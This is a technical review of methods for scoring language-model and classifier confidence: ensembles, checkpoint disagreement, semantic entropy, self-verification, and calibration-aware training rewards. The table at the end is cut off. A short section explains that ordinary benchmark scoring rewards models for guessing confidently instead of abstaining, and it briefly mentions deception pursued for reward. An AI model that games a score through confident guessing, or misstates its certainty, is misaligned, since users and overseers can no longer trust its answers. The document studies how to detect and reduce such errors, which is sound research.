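A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities for each class and uses the largest average as its confidence. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, the average is 0.70, whereas the first network alone would have given 0.95. An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

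Dropout sampling needs only one network. Developers often train networks with dropout, which switches off random units at each step to reduce overfitting. Dropout sampling keeps dropout active at runtime, runs the network several times on the same input and averages the results. It requires no extra training, but ten samples require ten runs, and the network must contain dropout layers. The benefit can be very small. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) compared methods on CIFAR-10. At an error rate of about 2%, coverage was 85.8% with the ordinary softmax score and 86.1% with dropout sampling.

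Their own method reached 91.2%. It relies on checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save as training proceeds. Easy inputs tend to get their final answer early in training, while the answers to hard inputs keep changing until late. The system runs each checkpoint on the input and records whether its answer differs from that of the finished network. In the later version that Rabanser describes in his thesis, the error score is:

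s(x) = Σ (t/T)^k · a_t

Here T is the number of checkpoints, and a_t is 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the final answer and 0 otherwise. The exponent k gives more weight to late disagreements. With 50 checkpoints and k = 2, a disagreement at the 10th adds 0.04 to the score and one at the 45th adds 0.81.

The method requires no extra training, but it needs checkpoints saved during training, which a company that buys a finished model rarely has. Running them also takes a lot of compute. The method did well with 25 to 50 checkpoints, and adding more brought small gains, mainly when the system answered only a small share of its inputs. Ten were enough when the system rejected no more than 30% to 50% of its inputs.

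Rabanser compared these methods on CIFAR-100 after matching the networks' accuracy, so any difference came from the ranking. Without rejection, all had an error rate of 24.9%.

| Score | Networks to train | Runs per input | Selective risk at 80% coverage | Selective risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 1 | 1 | 17.9% | 7.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | 15.3% | 5.2% |
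| Checkpoint disagreement | 1 | 1 per checkpoint | 15.4% | 5.4% |
| Ensemble and checkpoints combined | 10 | 10 per checkpoint | 15.0% | 5.1% |

An ensemble reduces the error rate by about 2.6 percentage points at 80% coverage. Adding checkpoints reduces it by only another 0.3 points, so doing so would rarely be worthwhile.

The results on medical images are less favourable. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound. None consistently beat the softmax score. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate, but they were not consistently better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These ensembles had only three networks, which may explain part of the difference from Rabanser's results. An operator considering an ensemble should measure its effect on accuracy separately from its effect on telling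 right answers from wrong ones, since a better single model might provide the same gain in accuracy with less compute.

### Distance to known examples

Softmax probabilities don't show whether an input resembles anything in the training data. Distance-based scores are designed to measure this. One of them, TrustScore, compares the input's activations just before the network's final layer with those of the training examples. The score is the distance to the nearest example from any class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest example from the predicted class. If a photograph classified as a cat is 2 units from the nearest cat and 6 from the nearest example of another class, its TrustScore is 3. A score below 1 means the photograph is closer to an example of another class, which suggests an error.

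TrustScore doesn't require retraining the classifier, but the system has to store activations for the training examples and search them for every input. The score also depends on how well the activations separate the classes. In Bernhardt and colleagues' tests, TrustScore did well on several datasets but much worse than softmax on kidney-cell images and chest X-rays, where the activations for different classes overlapped more.

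### The 2024 benchmark and later evidence

By 2024 researchers had proposed many selective classification methods but had usually compared only a few at a time. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), Pugnana, Perini and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 image and 24 tabular. Some methods used softmax scores or ensembles. Others trained the classifier with an extra "abstain" class, or trained a separate part of the network to decide which inputs to accept. For each of seven target coverages from 70% to 99%, the researchers set each method's threshold on a calibration set and measured errors on separate test data.

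No method was clearly best in the benchmark. An ensemble of ten networks with averaged softmax probabilities ranked first at every coverage, but at least nine other methods were always statistically indistinguishable from it. The plain softmax score was close behind. To compare datasets of different difficulty, the benchmark divided each method's error rate by that of always guessing the most common class. At 70% coverage, this ratio was 0.117 for the ensemble and 0.127 for softmax on tasks with more than two classes. On two-class tasks, the ratios were 0.365 and 0.363, so the ensemble did no better than a single network.

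How an ensemble's outputs are combined also matters. A version that used the entropy of the networks' outputs, instead of the average softmax score, did significantly worse than the best methods in at least one comparison.

The benchmark also included seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods rejected so many of these rarer cases that their share of accepted inputs fell to less than half its normal level. For example, if 10% of patients were ill, fewer than 5% of those the system diagnosed would be. Average error rates hide this problem, since the system could achieve a low selective risk mainly by answering for healthy people. Only two methods, both designed for unbalanced classes, avoided the problem. Operators should therefore check coverage and errors for each class.

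The benchmark used one network design per dataset and included no text, so its rankings may not apply to language models. Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 experiments, also mainly on images, support its high ranking of ensembles. Averaging the predictions of five networks brought accuracy closer to that of a perfect ranking than temperature scaling or a special training method did.

### Token probabilities in language models

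A language model applies the same softmax at every step, with each token in its vocabulary as a class. Since the product of an answer's token probabilities quickly becomes tiny, researchers usually add their logarithms instead. For an answer y of L tokens to a question x, the sequence log-likelihood is:

ln P(y | x) = ln p(y_1 | x) + ln p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + ln p(y_L | x, y_1, …, y_{L−1})

The negative of the probability a model assigns to its own output serves as an error score. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities, but some commercial services don't provide them to customers.

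To offset the score's tendency to rise with the length of the answer, length normalisation divides it by the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average:

perplexity = exp(−ln P(y | x) / L)

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means the geometric mean of the token probabilities was one half. Ranking answers from lowest to highest perplexity gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest geometric mean.

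The invented answers below show how much the ranking depends on length, assuming each word is one token. "Paris" has a probability of 0.6. The tokens of "The capital of France is Paris" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.90, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. The last answer is a 20-token sentence in which a wrong year has a probability of 0.2 and every other token has 0.99.

| Answer | Negative log-likelihood | Perplexity |
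|---|---|---|
| "Paris" (right) | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" (right) | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| 20-token sentence with a wrong year | 1.80 | 1.09 |

The log-likelihood correctly ranks the sentence with the error as the riskiest, though partly because that sentence is the longest. Perplexity ranks it as the safest, because averaging with 19 easy tokens offsets the doubtful one. Scoring an answer by its least probable token avoids this averaging, but it can flag a correct answer just because it contains an unusual word.

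### One answer, many wordings

A language model spreads the probability of one answer over many wordings, a problem that even a perfect correction for length would not fix. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.25, "The capital is Paris" 0.20 and "Paris, France" 0.15, for a total of 0.90. Asked for a year, the same model might give "1912" a probability of 0.50 and divide the rest among other years. An error score equal to one minus the probability of the most likely wording would be 0.70 for "Paris" and 0.50 for "1912", although by the model's own probabilities Paris is far more likely to be right.

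Length normalisation can't fix this, because much of the uncertainty about wording falls on the first few tokens. In the sentence about France, the least probable token is "The", and its probability of 0.30 shows only that the model could have started differently. Another problem is that token probabilities measure how likely the text is rather than whether it is true, so a common misconception may have a high probability.

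The problem largely disappears when the format allows only one wording per answer. If a model must reply with A, B, C or D, the system can take the probabilities of those four tokens, rescale them to sum to 1 and use the same scores as for a classifier.

Open-ended tasks don't allow this, and one alternative is to ignore the model's probabilities. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so for image captions, using distance to known examples instead. A second model converts images and text into lists of numbers, placing an image close to text that describes it. The system retrieves similar images from a reference collection, averages the numbers for their captions, and measures how close the new caption is to that average. It then compares this result with the results for plausible but wrong captions. The method needs no training and beat a direct comparison of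 image and caption, but it requires a second model and a suitable collection of examples.

A system can also estimate the total probability of a meaning by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. It samples answers because it cannot list every sentence that means "Paris".

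## Asking the same question several times and measuring disagreement

Agreement between repeated answers is evidence of correctness only if a model repeats what it has learned and varies when it is guessing. *Semantic Entropy Probes*, by Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), gives the example of asking a model for the capital of France three times. A model that has learned the fact answers Paris each time, while one that hasn't may answer Naples, Rome and Berlin. This happens because a language model picks its tokens by random sampling, which nearly always produces the same answer if training has made that answer far more probable than the rest, but may produce a different one each time if the probability is spread over many answers.

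### How to compute semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023. The best-known account is the *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The computation has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The system asks the model the same question several times, typically ten. It also generates one answer at a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, and this is the answer it scores.
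2. **Group by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second model judges this after reading the question, because "Canberra" only makes a statement as a reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" The system compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
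3. **Estimate a probability for each group.** In theory, the probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences s that express it: P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x). In practice, the system adds up the probabilities of the sampled ones and rescales the totals to sum to 1. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group, which requires no access to token probabilities.
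4. **Compute the entropy** over the groups: SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x).

Suppose ten answers to the question about Australia consist of six that mean Canberra, three that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne. The discrete version gives:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. With ten samples, it ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when no two agree.

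Grouping removes the uncertainty about wording that distorts token probabilities. In the earlier example, a model divided 0.90 of its probability among four ways of saying "Paris". If it gives "Lyon" the remaining 0.10, the entropy is 1.54 over the five wordings but 0.33 over the two meanings.

### The experiments in Nature

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school mathematics. The models answered in one sentence, and GPT-4 graded the answers, so the results don't depend on the word-overlap labels that have inflated other scores.

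| Error predictor | Average AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it its own samples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

The most informative comparison is between semantic entropy and entropy over wordings, since both scores start from repeated answers and differ mainly in how they group them. Semantic entropy was also stable, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and its discrete version did about as well.

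Several of these question sets come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers withheld it because the models otherwise made too few mistakes to study. The models therefore had to guess on many questions, which suited the method. A system that answers from supplied documents may make different mistakes.

### Errors the model repeats

If all ten answers are Sydney, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten answers of Canberra would get the same score. The model samples from its token probabilities, which favor a misconception that was more common in the training data than the fact. Drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses the term "wrong-consensus trap" for cases in which false answers pass a threshold because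 they agree.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples per question. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the samples were nearly unanimous in both cases. The multiple-choice version appears to be somewhat easier. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.69 on it with four newer models.

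In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all meant the same as the model's wrong main answer. They tested error predictors on four models and two question sets, separately on self-consistent errors and on the others. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones.

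The second range largely follows from how the researchers selected the errors. They chose errors on which the samples agree, so the entropy of those errors is close to zero and few right answers can have lower entropy. The results for other predictors are more informative because the selection did not determine them. The range for average token probability fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. The range for probes trained on the same question set fell least, from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86.

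The overall AUROC depends on the mix of inconsistent and self-consistent errors. If the set of correct answers stays the same, it is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The overall AUROC would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, and 0.63 if three fifths were.

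Measuring disagreement may catch a smaller share of errors as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. They suspect that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but did not test either cause.

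Farquhar and colleagues had already limited their claim to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. They argue that learned misconceptions, deception in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning have different causes and need separate methods. They also point out that the trained probe could in principle detect any kind of error, yet semantic entropy performed better, which suggests that confabulations made up a large share of the mistakes.

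This is a fair defence of the method, and the evidence for it was good for the models of the time. It helps an operator less, because selective risk counts every wrong answer, whatever its cause. Low semantic entropy shows that the model is not guessing, but the operator needs other evidence that what the model learned is true. A second model can supply some of that evidence. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

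### Variants that need only text

Semantic entropy gives each question one score, regardless of which answer the user receives. In the example with three groups, the score is 0.90 whether the system returns Canberra or Melbourne. SelfCheckGPT instead scores the answer itself. The 2023 paper of the same name introduced it for longer texts and tested it on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people.

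The system samples further answers and checks each sentence of the original answer against them. In the version that uses an entailment model, a sentence's error score is the average probability that a sampled answer contradicts it. If five samples contradict "She was born in 1912" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.58. In the Australian example, with a perfect entailment model, Canberra would score 0.4 and Melbourne 0.9.

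*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a review, lists four other ways to compare the texts: text similarity, automatically generated questions, word-sequence frequencies, and prompting a language model. Prompting did best in the original tests but required a lot of computation. Scoring whole sentences has another drawback, because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one.

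Lexical similarity takes less computation. The system measures how many words each pair of answers shares, averages over the pairs, and treats low overlap as a sign of error. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a related score that counts how often each word of an answer occurs across all the samples and flags answers with rare words. Neither score needs an entailment model, but both rely on word overlap, which can be high even when answers contradict each other. For example, "She was born in 1912" and "She was born in 1921" have four of their five words in common.

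Embeddings offer a compromise. They represent texts as lists of numbers, with texts of related meaning close together. Wang and Zhang compared several of these approaches on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using 500 questions from each of three open-ended sets and five samples per question.

| How the method compares answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.783 |
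| Average entailment between all pairs | 0.782 |
| Embedding similarity between answers to reworded questions | 0.776 |
| Average embedding similarity between all pairs | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 |

Wang and Zhang conclude that entailment generally works better than embeddings, because two answers can have similar embeddings and still disagree on a date or a name. Semantic entropy uses entailment but still comes last in this table, probably because it reduces each comparison to a yes or no. The two best methods keep the entailment model's probabilities, so they can account for partial agreement.

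These differences are small compared with the variation between settings. Semantic entropy alone ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the 12 combinations of model and question set, and its average was lowest for GPT-5-mini, at 0.72. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies the wording of its answers more, which makes them harder to compare. A larger share of self-consistent errors would also lower the average.

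How well disagreement predicts errors also depends on the task. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 scores on three older open models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Text-only scores that measure contradictions between samples were useful for assessing short factual answers and the quality of long ones. They did less well at detecting statements that a supplied document didn't support, or answers to questions about things that don't exist.

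### Cost, samples, temperature and the entailment judge

Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. A system can draw the samples in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The entailment checks add more computation. Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison runs in both directions, so these come to 18 and 90 judgments.

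More samples generally improve the ranking, as Wang and Zhang found for sampling-based methods on Qwen3 4B. One reason is that a small sample can miss a real disagreement. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 80% of the time, the probability that all samples repeat it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, with five samples and 11% with ten. A small sample also allows few distinct scores. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values and many inputs tie, as they do after histogram binning.

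The sampling temperature, which works as in temperature scaling, changes how much the answers vary. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the chance that ten samples all give the first answer rises from 11% to 55%. Too low a temperature therefore makes guesses look consistent, while too high a one makes even well-learned answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference, whereas Tan and colleagues used 0.5. Changing the temperature shifts all the scores, so an operator should keep it fixed after choosing a threshold.

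If the entailment judge is too strict, it separates answers that agree and raises false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of a television service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly predicted an error. If the judge is too lenient, it merges conflicting answers and the method misses errors. For sentence-length answers, the researchers chose GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with people's. For checking short claims from biographies, a much smaller model trained to judge entailment worked better.

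An operator can also group the answers without a judge. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) groups them by their embeddings, with each group built around one central answer, and reports only a limited loss in AUROC. People can inspect these groups more easily than a series of entailment verdicts, but a group may still combine answers that differ in one crucial detail.

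### Predicting the entropy from one pass

Kossen and colleagues avoid repeated sampling at runtime by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations. To collect training data, they have the model answer each question once and store the activations from one layer. They then sample ten more answers and compute the semantic entropy. They split the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, choosing the cut-off that keeps the values in each group as close as possible to the group's average. The probe is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, and they train it to predict the group from the activations. Training needs no reference answers, so an operator can use questions from live traffic.

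The probe adds almost no computation at runtime. It can read the activations near the end of the answer or at the last token of the question. Reading them at the question is slightly less accurate, but the model doesn't have to generate an answer first. The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set. Some of the highest values are misleading because they came from a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these questions can have only a few different meanings, so a probe could score well just by recognising the type of question.

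Another experiment suggests that the probes respond to more than the type of question. When the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well these entropy probes and probes trained directly on right and wrong answers predict errors. Both did about equally well on familiar tasks. On tasks absent from the training data, the entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its activations than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. Full sampling still predicted errors better than either kind of probe. Because an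 entropy probe learns to reproduce semantic entropy, it should also give a low error score to a mistake that the model makes every time.

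## Asking the model how confident it is and training it to answer well

An operator can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This takes less compute than repeated sampling and, unlike a probe, doesn't require access to the model's activations. Developers can also train a model to give better estimates, although it is unclear how far such training carries over to new subjects.

### Three ways to ask

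The simplest method is stated confidence, where the model reports in words or numbers how likely its answer is to be right. The prompt might read: "What is the capital of Australia? Give your answer, then the probability from 0% to 100% that it is right." If the reply is "Sydney, 80%", a program extracts the number and computes an error score of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) instead offered ten classes, from "No chance" for 0 to 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1, and told the model not to explain its choice. Stated confidence works with any commercial service, but the scores are coarse. With only ten classes, many answers tie.

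The second method shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it gives to the word "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this score P(True). The prompt might read: "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Sydney. Is the proposed answer True or False?" The system reads the probabilities of the next token without generating a reply. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes the score in a way equivalent to:

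P(True) = T / (T + F)

Here T is the total probability of the tokens that spell "True", including versions in capitals or with a leading space, and F is the same total for "False". If T is 0.45 and F is 0.15, P(True) is 0.75 and the error score is 0.25.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models generally judged their answers better. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration more than it improved AUROC. Showing the model several of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. The *Nature* experiments used a variant of this kind, which did worse than semantic entropy.

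The third method is self-verification, in which the model checks its answer in a second pass. Kumaran and colleagues returned each answer to the model with the instruction "Verify your answer. Correct?" and let it reply only Y or N. A system that reads only the letter gets an error score of 0 for Y and 1 for N, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. If the system reads the letter's probability instead, the check becomes a form of P(True).

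### How well stated confidence ranks errors

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions, and it answered 75.5% correctly. Its stated confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74, no better than the 0.76 from average token log-probability, which was already available. Stated confidence was better calibrated, however, with an expected calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for log-probability.

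Newer models don't rank their errors especially well either, at least in chemistry. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each prompt gave the measured value of a property for between 30 and 1,000 molecules and asked the model to predict it for one more. The model also had to state a standard deviation, such that the measured value would fall within that distance of its prediction about 68% of the time.

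Because the answers are numbers, Busch and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure whether larger stated uncertainties went with larger errors. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. On three datasets that the models had not memorised, the correlation was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46. Conventional statistical models trained on the same molecules did about as well.

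The correlation rose to between about 0.4 and 0.6 on a fourth dataset, of published solubilities that most of the models had partly memorised. On this dataset, the stated uncertainty partly reflected whether a model could recall the published value. Testing on well-known public questions can therefore make stated confidence look more useful than it will be on an operator's own data.

### When a second pass is worth its cost

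In a May 2026 study, Phalod examines whether self-verification improves on scores that need no second pass. The study covers five small open models and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

For each question, the model computed every option's log-probability, both summed and averaged over the option's tokens. Phalod applied a softmax to the sums and, separately, to the averages, and used the largest probability from each as a confidence score. For self-verification, Phalod took the option with the highest average as the model's answer and had the same model judge it True or False. The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B.

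| Test and score | AUROC | Selective risk at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, average log-probability | 0.555 | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge, self-verification | 0.886 | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, summed log-probability | 0.753 | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA, average log-probability | 0.593 | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA, self-verification | 0.667 | 35.1% | 0.3% |
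| TruthfulQA, summed log-probability | 0.742 | 25.7% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, the check raised coverage (the share of questions the system could answer) at a 10% error rate from 0.9% with the average to 46.3%. Most of that gain is due to the average being a weak baseline, because the sum reached 33.4% without a second pass. On TruthfulQA, the check did not help at that error rate, while the sum let the system answer 11.8% of the questions.

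Part of the sum's advantage comes from choosing better answers. On ARC-Challenge, the most confident 80% of the sum's answers were enough to get 61.2% of all the questions right, while the average got 60.2% right with all of its answers counted. Phalod did not run the check on the answers chosen by the sum, so it is unknown whether combining the check with the sum would do better still.

Results for the other models varied widely. Self-verification raised the AUROC of Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B on ARC-Challenge by about 0.21 over the average. For a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, self-verification did worse than the average on both tests. That model could not write out any reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.363, so its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones.

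Changing only the opening sentence of the check's prompt also raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. The check sometimes improved the ranking of the probabilities but worsened their calibration. For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, the calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.24.

Phalod suggests that a model may be able to detect an error in its reasoning but not a falsehood it has learned. The paper presents this as an interpretation, because the two tests differ in several ways. This interpretation would be consistent with semantic entropy failing to detect errors that a model repeats every time.

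### Where the verdict comes from

In April 2026, Kumaran and colleagues investigated how a model can reject an answer it has just given. At each step, their models picked the most probable token, so the token probabilities gave no direct sign that the answer was wrong. The researchers proposed that the model evaluates the finished answer in a partly separate computation. They compared this to a person who cannot recall a name but can still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

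Gemma marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 755 would be right and 245 wrong, and the check would flag about 15 of the right answers and 78 of the wrong ones. Withholding the flagged answers would lower the error rate from 24.5% to 18.4% and leave 91% of the questions answered. An operator could catch more errors by accepting an answer only when the probability of "Y" is high.

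When the researchers had GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers and presented them as a candidate's, Gemma separated right from wrong better than it had with its own answers and was less inclined to reply Y. Gemma's own errors are the answers it found most probable, so they are likely to be harder for it to catch than another model's errors. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma favours its own work.

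To find the source of the verdicts, Kumaran and colleagues first tried to predict them from the model's outputs. Among wrong answers, stated confidence could distinguish the errors Gemma would flag from those it would accept (AUROC 0.74), but the average token log-probability could not (0.48).

They then trained a probe on the activations at the line break after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later instruction to verify. The probe separated the errors the model flagged from those it accepted with an AUROC of at least 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outputs. The information behind the verdict was therefore present before the model was told to check.

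Two interventions tested whether the model uses this information. The first replaced the representation of the answer with an average over other answers, which almost eliminated error detection. Restoring the original activations at the line break in one middle layer recovered about 74% of it. The second removed the information at the line break alone, which had no effect. In the middle layers, removing it from both the line break and the last token of the answer impaired error detection more than removing it from the last token alone. The model appears to keep the evaluation in both places. Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

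These probes predict the model's verdict, which misses most errors. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would miss the same errors, unlike one trained on answers labelled right or wrong. The experiments show that the model's check draws on more than token probabilities, but the check is still unreliable.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The researchers prove that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Under their assumptions, the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid.

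Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share that never appears. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will give wrong dates for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

In the second stage, developers refine the model and compare versions on tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining unless p is 0. If two models have the same knowledge and only one abstains when unsure, the other scores higher. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong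 dates.

Their later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proposes tests that state the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right then earns p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

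### Rewarding an honest probability

A fixed penalty teaches a model when to abstain at one level of risk. Rewarding accurate confidence could instead give the operator a score to use at any threshold. Many developers use reinforcement learning, which has the model generate answers and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for mathematics and code is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward has the same flaw as the tests, and it ignores the model's stated confidence.

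Damani and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give the formula:

reward = c − (s − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the stated confidence. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The penalty is (1 − s)² if it is right and s² if it is wrong, so its average is:

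p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on s. It is smallest, at 0, when s equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1.

Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between s and c, its average would be p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. When p is 0.7, this average is 0.42 if the model states 0.7 but only 0.30 if it states 1, so training would encourage overconfidence.

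The separate point for a right answer is also necessary. Without it, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The point removes this incentive because a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right gets an average reward of p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

A proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score when it reports its actual confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that training will teach the model to give different probabilities for different questions. The model could still state its average accuracy every time, which is calibrated but useless for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct.

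### Rewarding the ranking directly

In July 2026, Luo and colleagues trained models to rank their right answers above their wrong ones. Their target is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. They collect a batch of N answers and rank them from the lowest stated confidence (r = 1) to the highest (r = N). The answer at rank r has the weight:

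w(r) = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

The total reward adds the weight of each right answer and subtracts the weight of each wrong one. With four answers, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, from lowest to highest confidence. If only one answer is wrong, the total is 3.50 when that answer has the lowest confidence and −0.17 when it has the highest. Confident errors reduce the reward most because they remain among the accepted answers even at low coverage.

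The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with each of the three rewards on questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the results on questions of the same kind.

| Training reward | Calibration error | Selective risk at 10% coverage | Selective risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.57 | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.05 | 46.5% | 49.6% |
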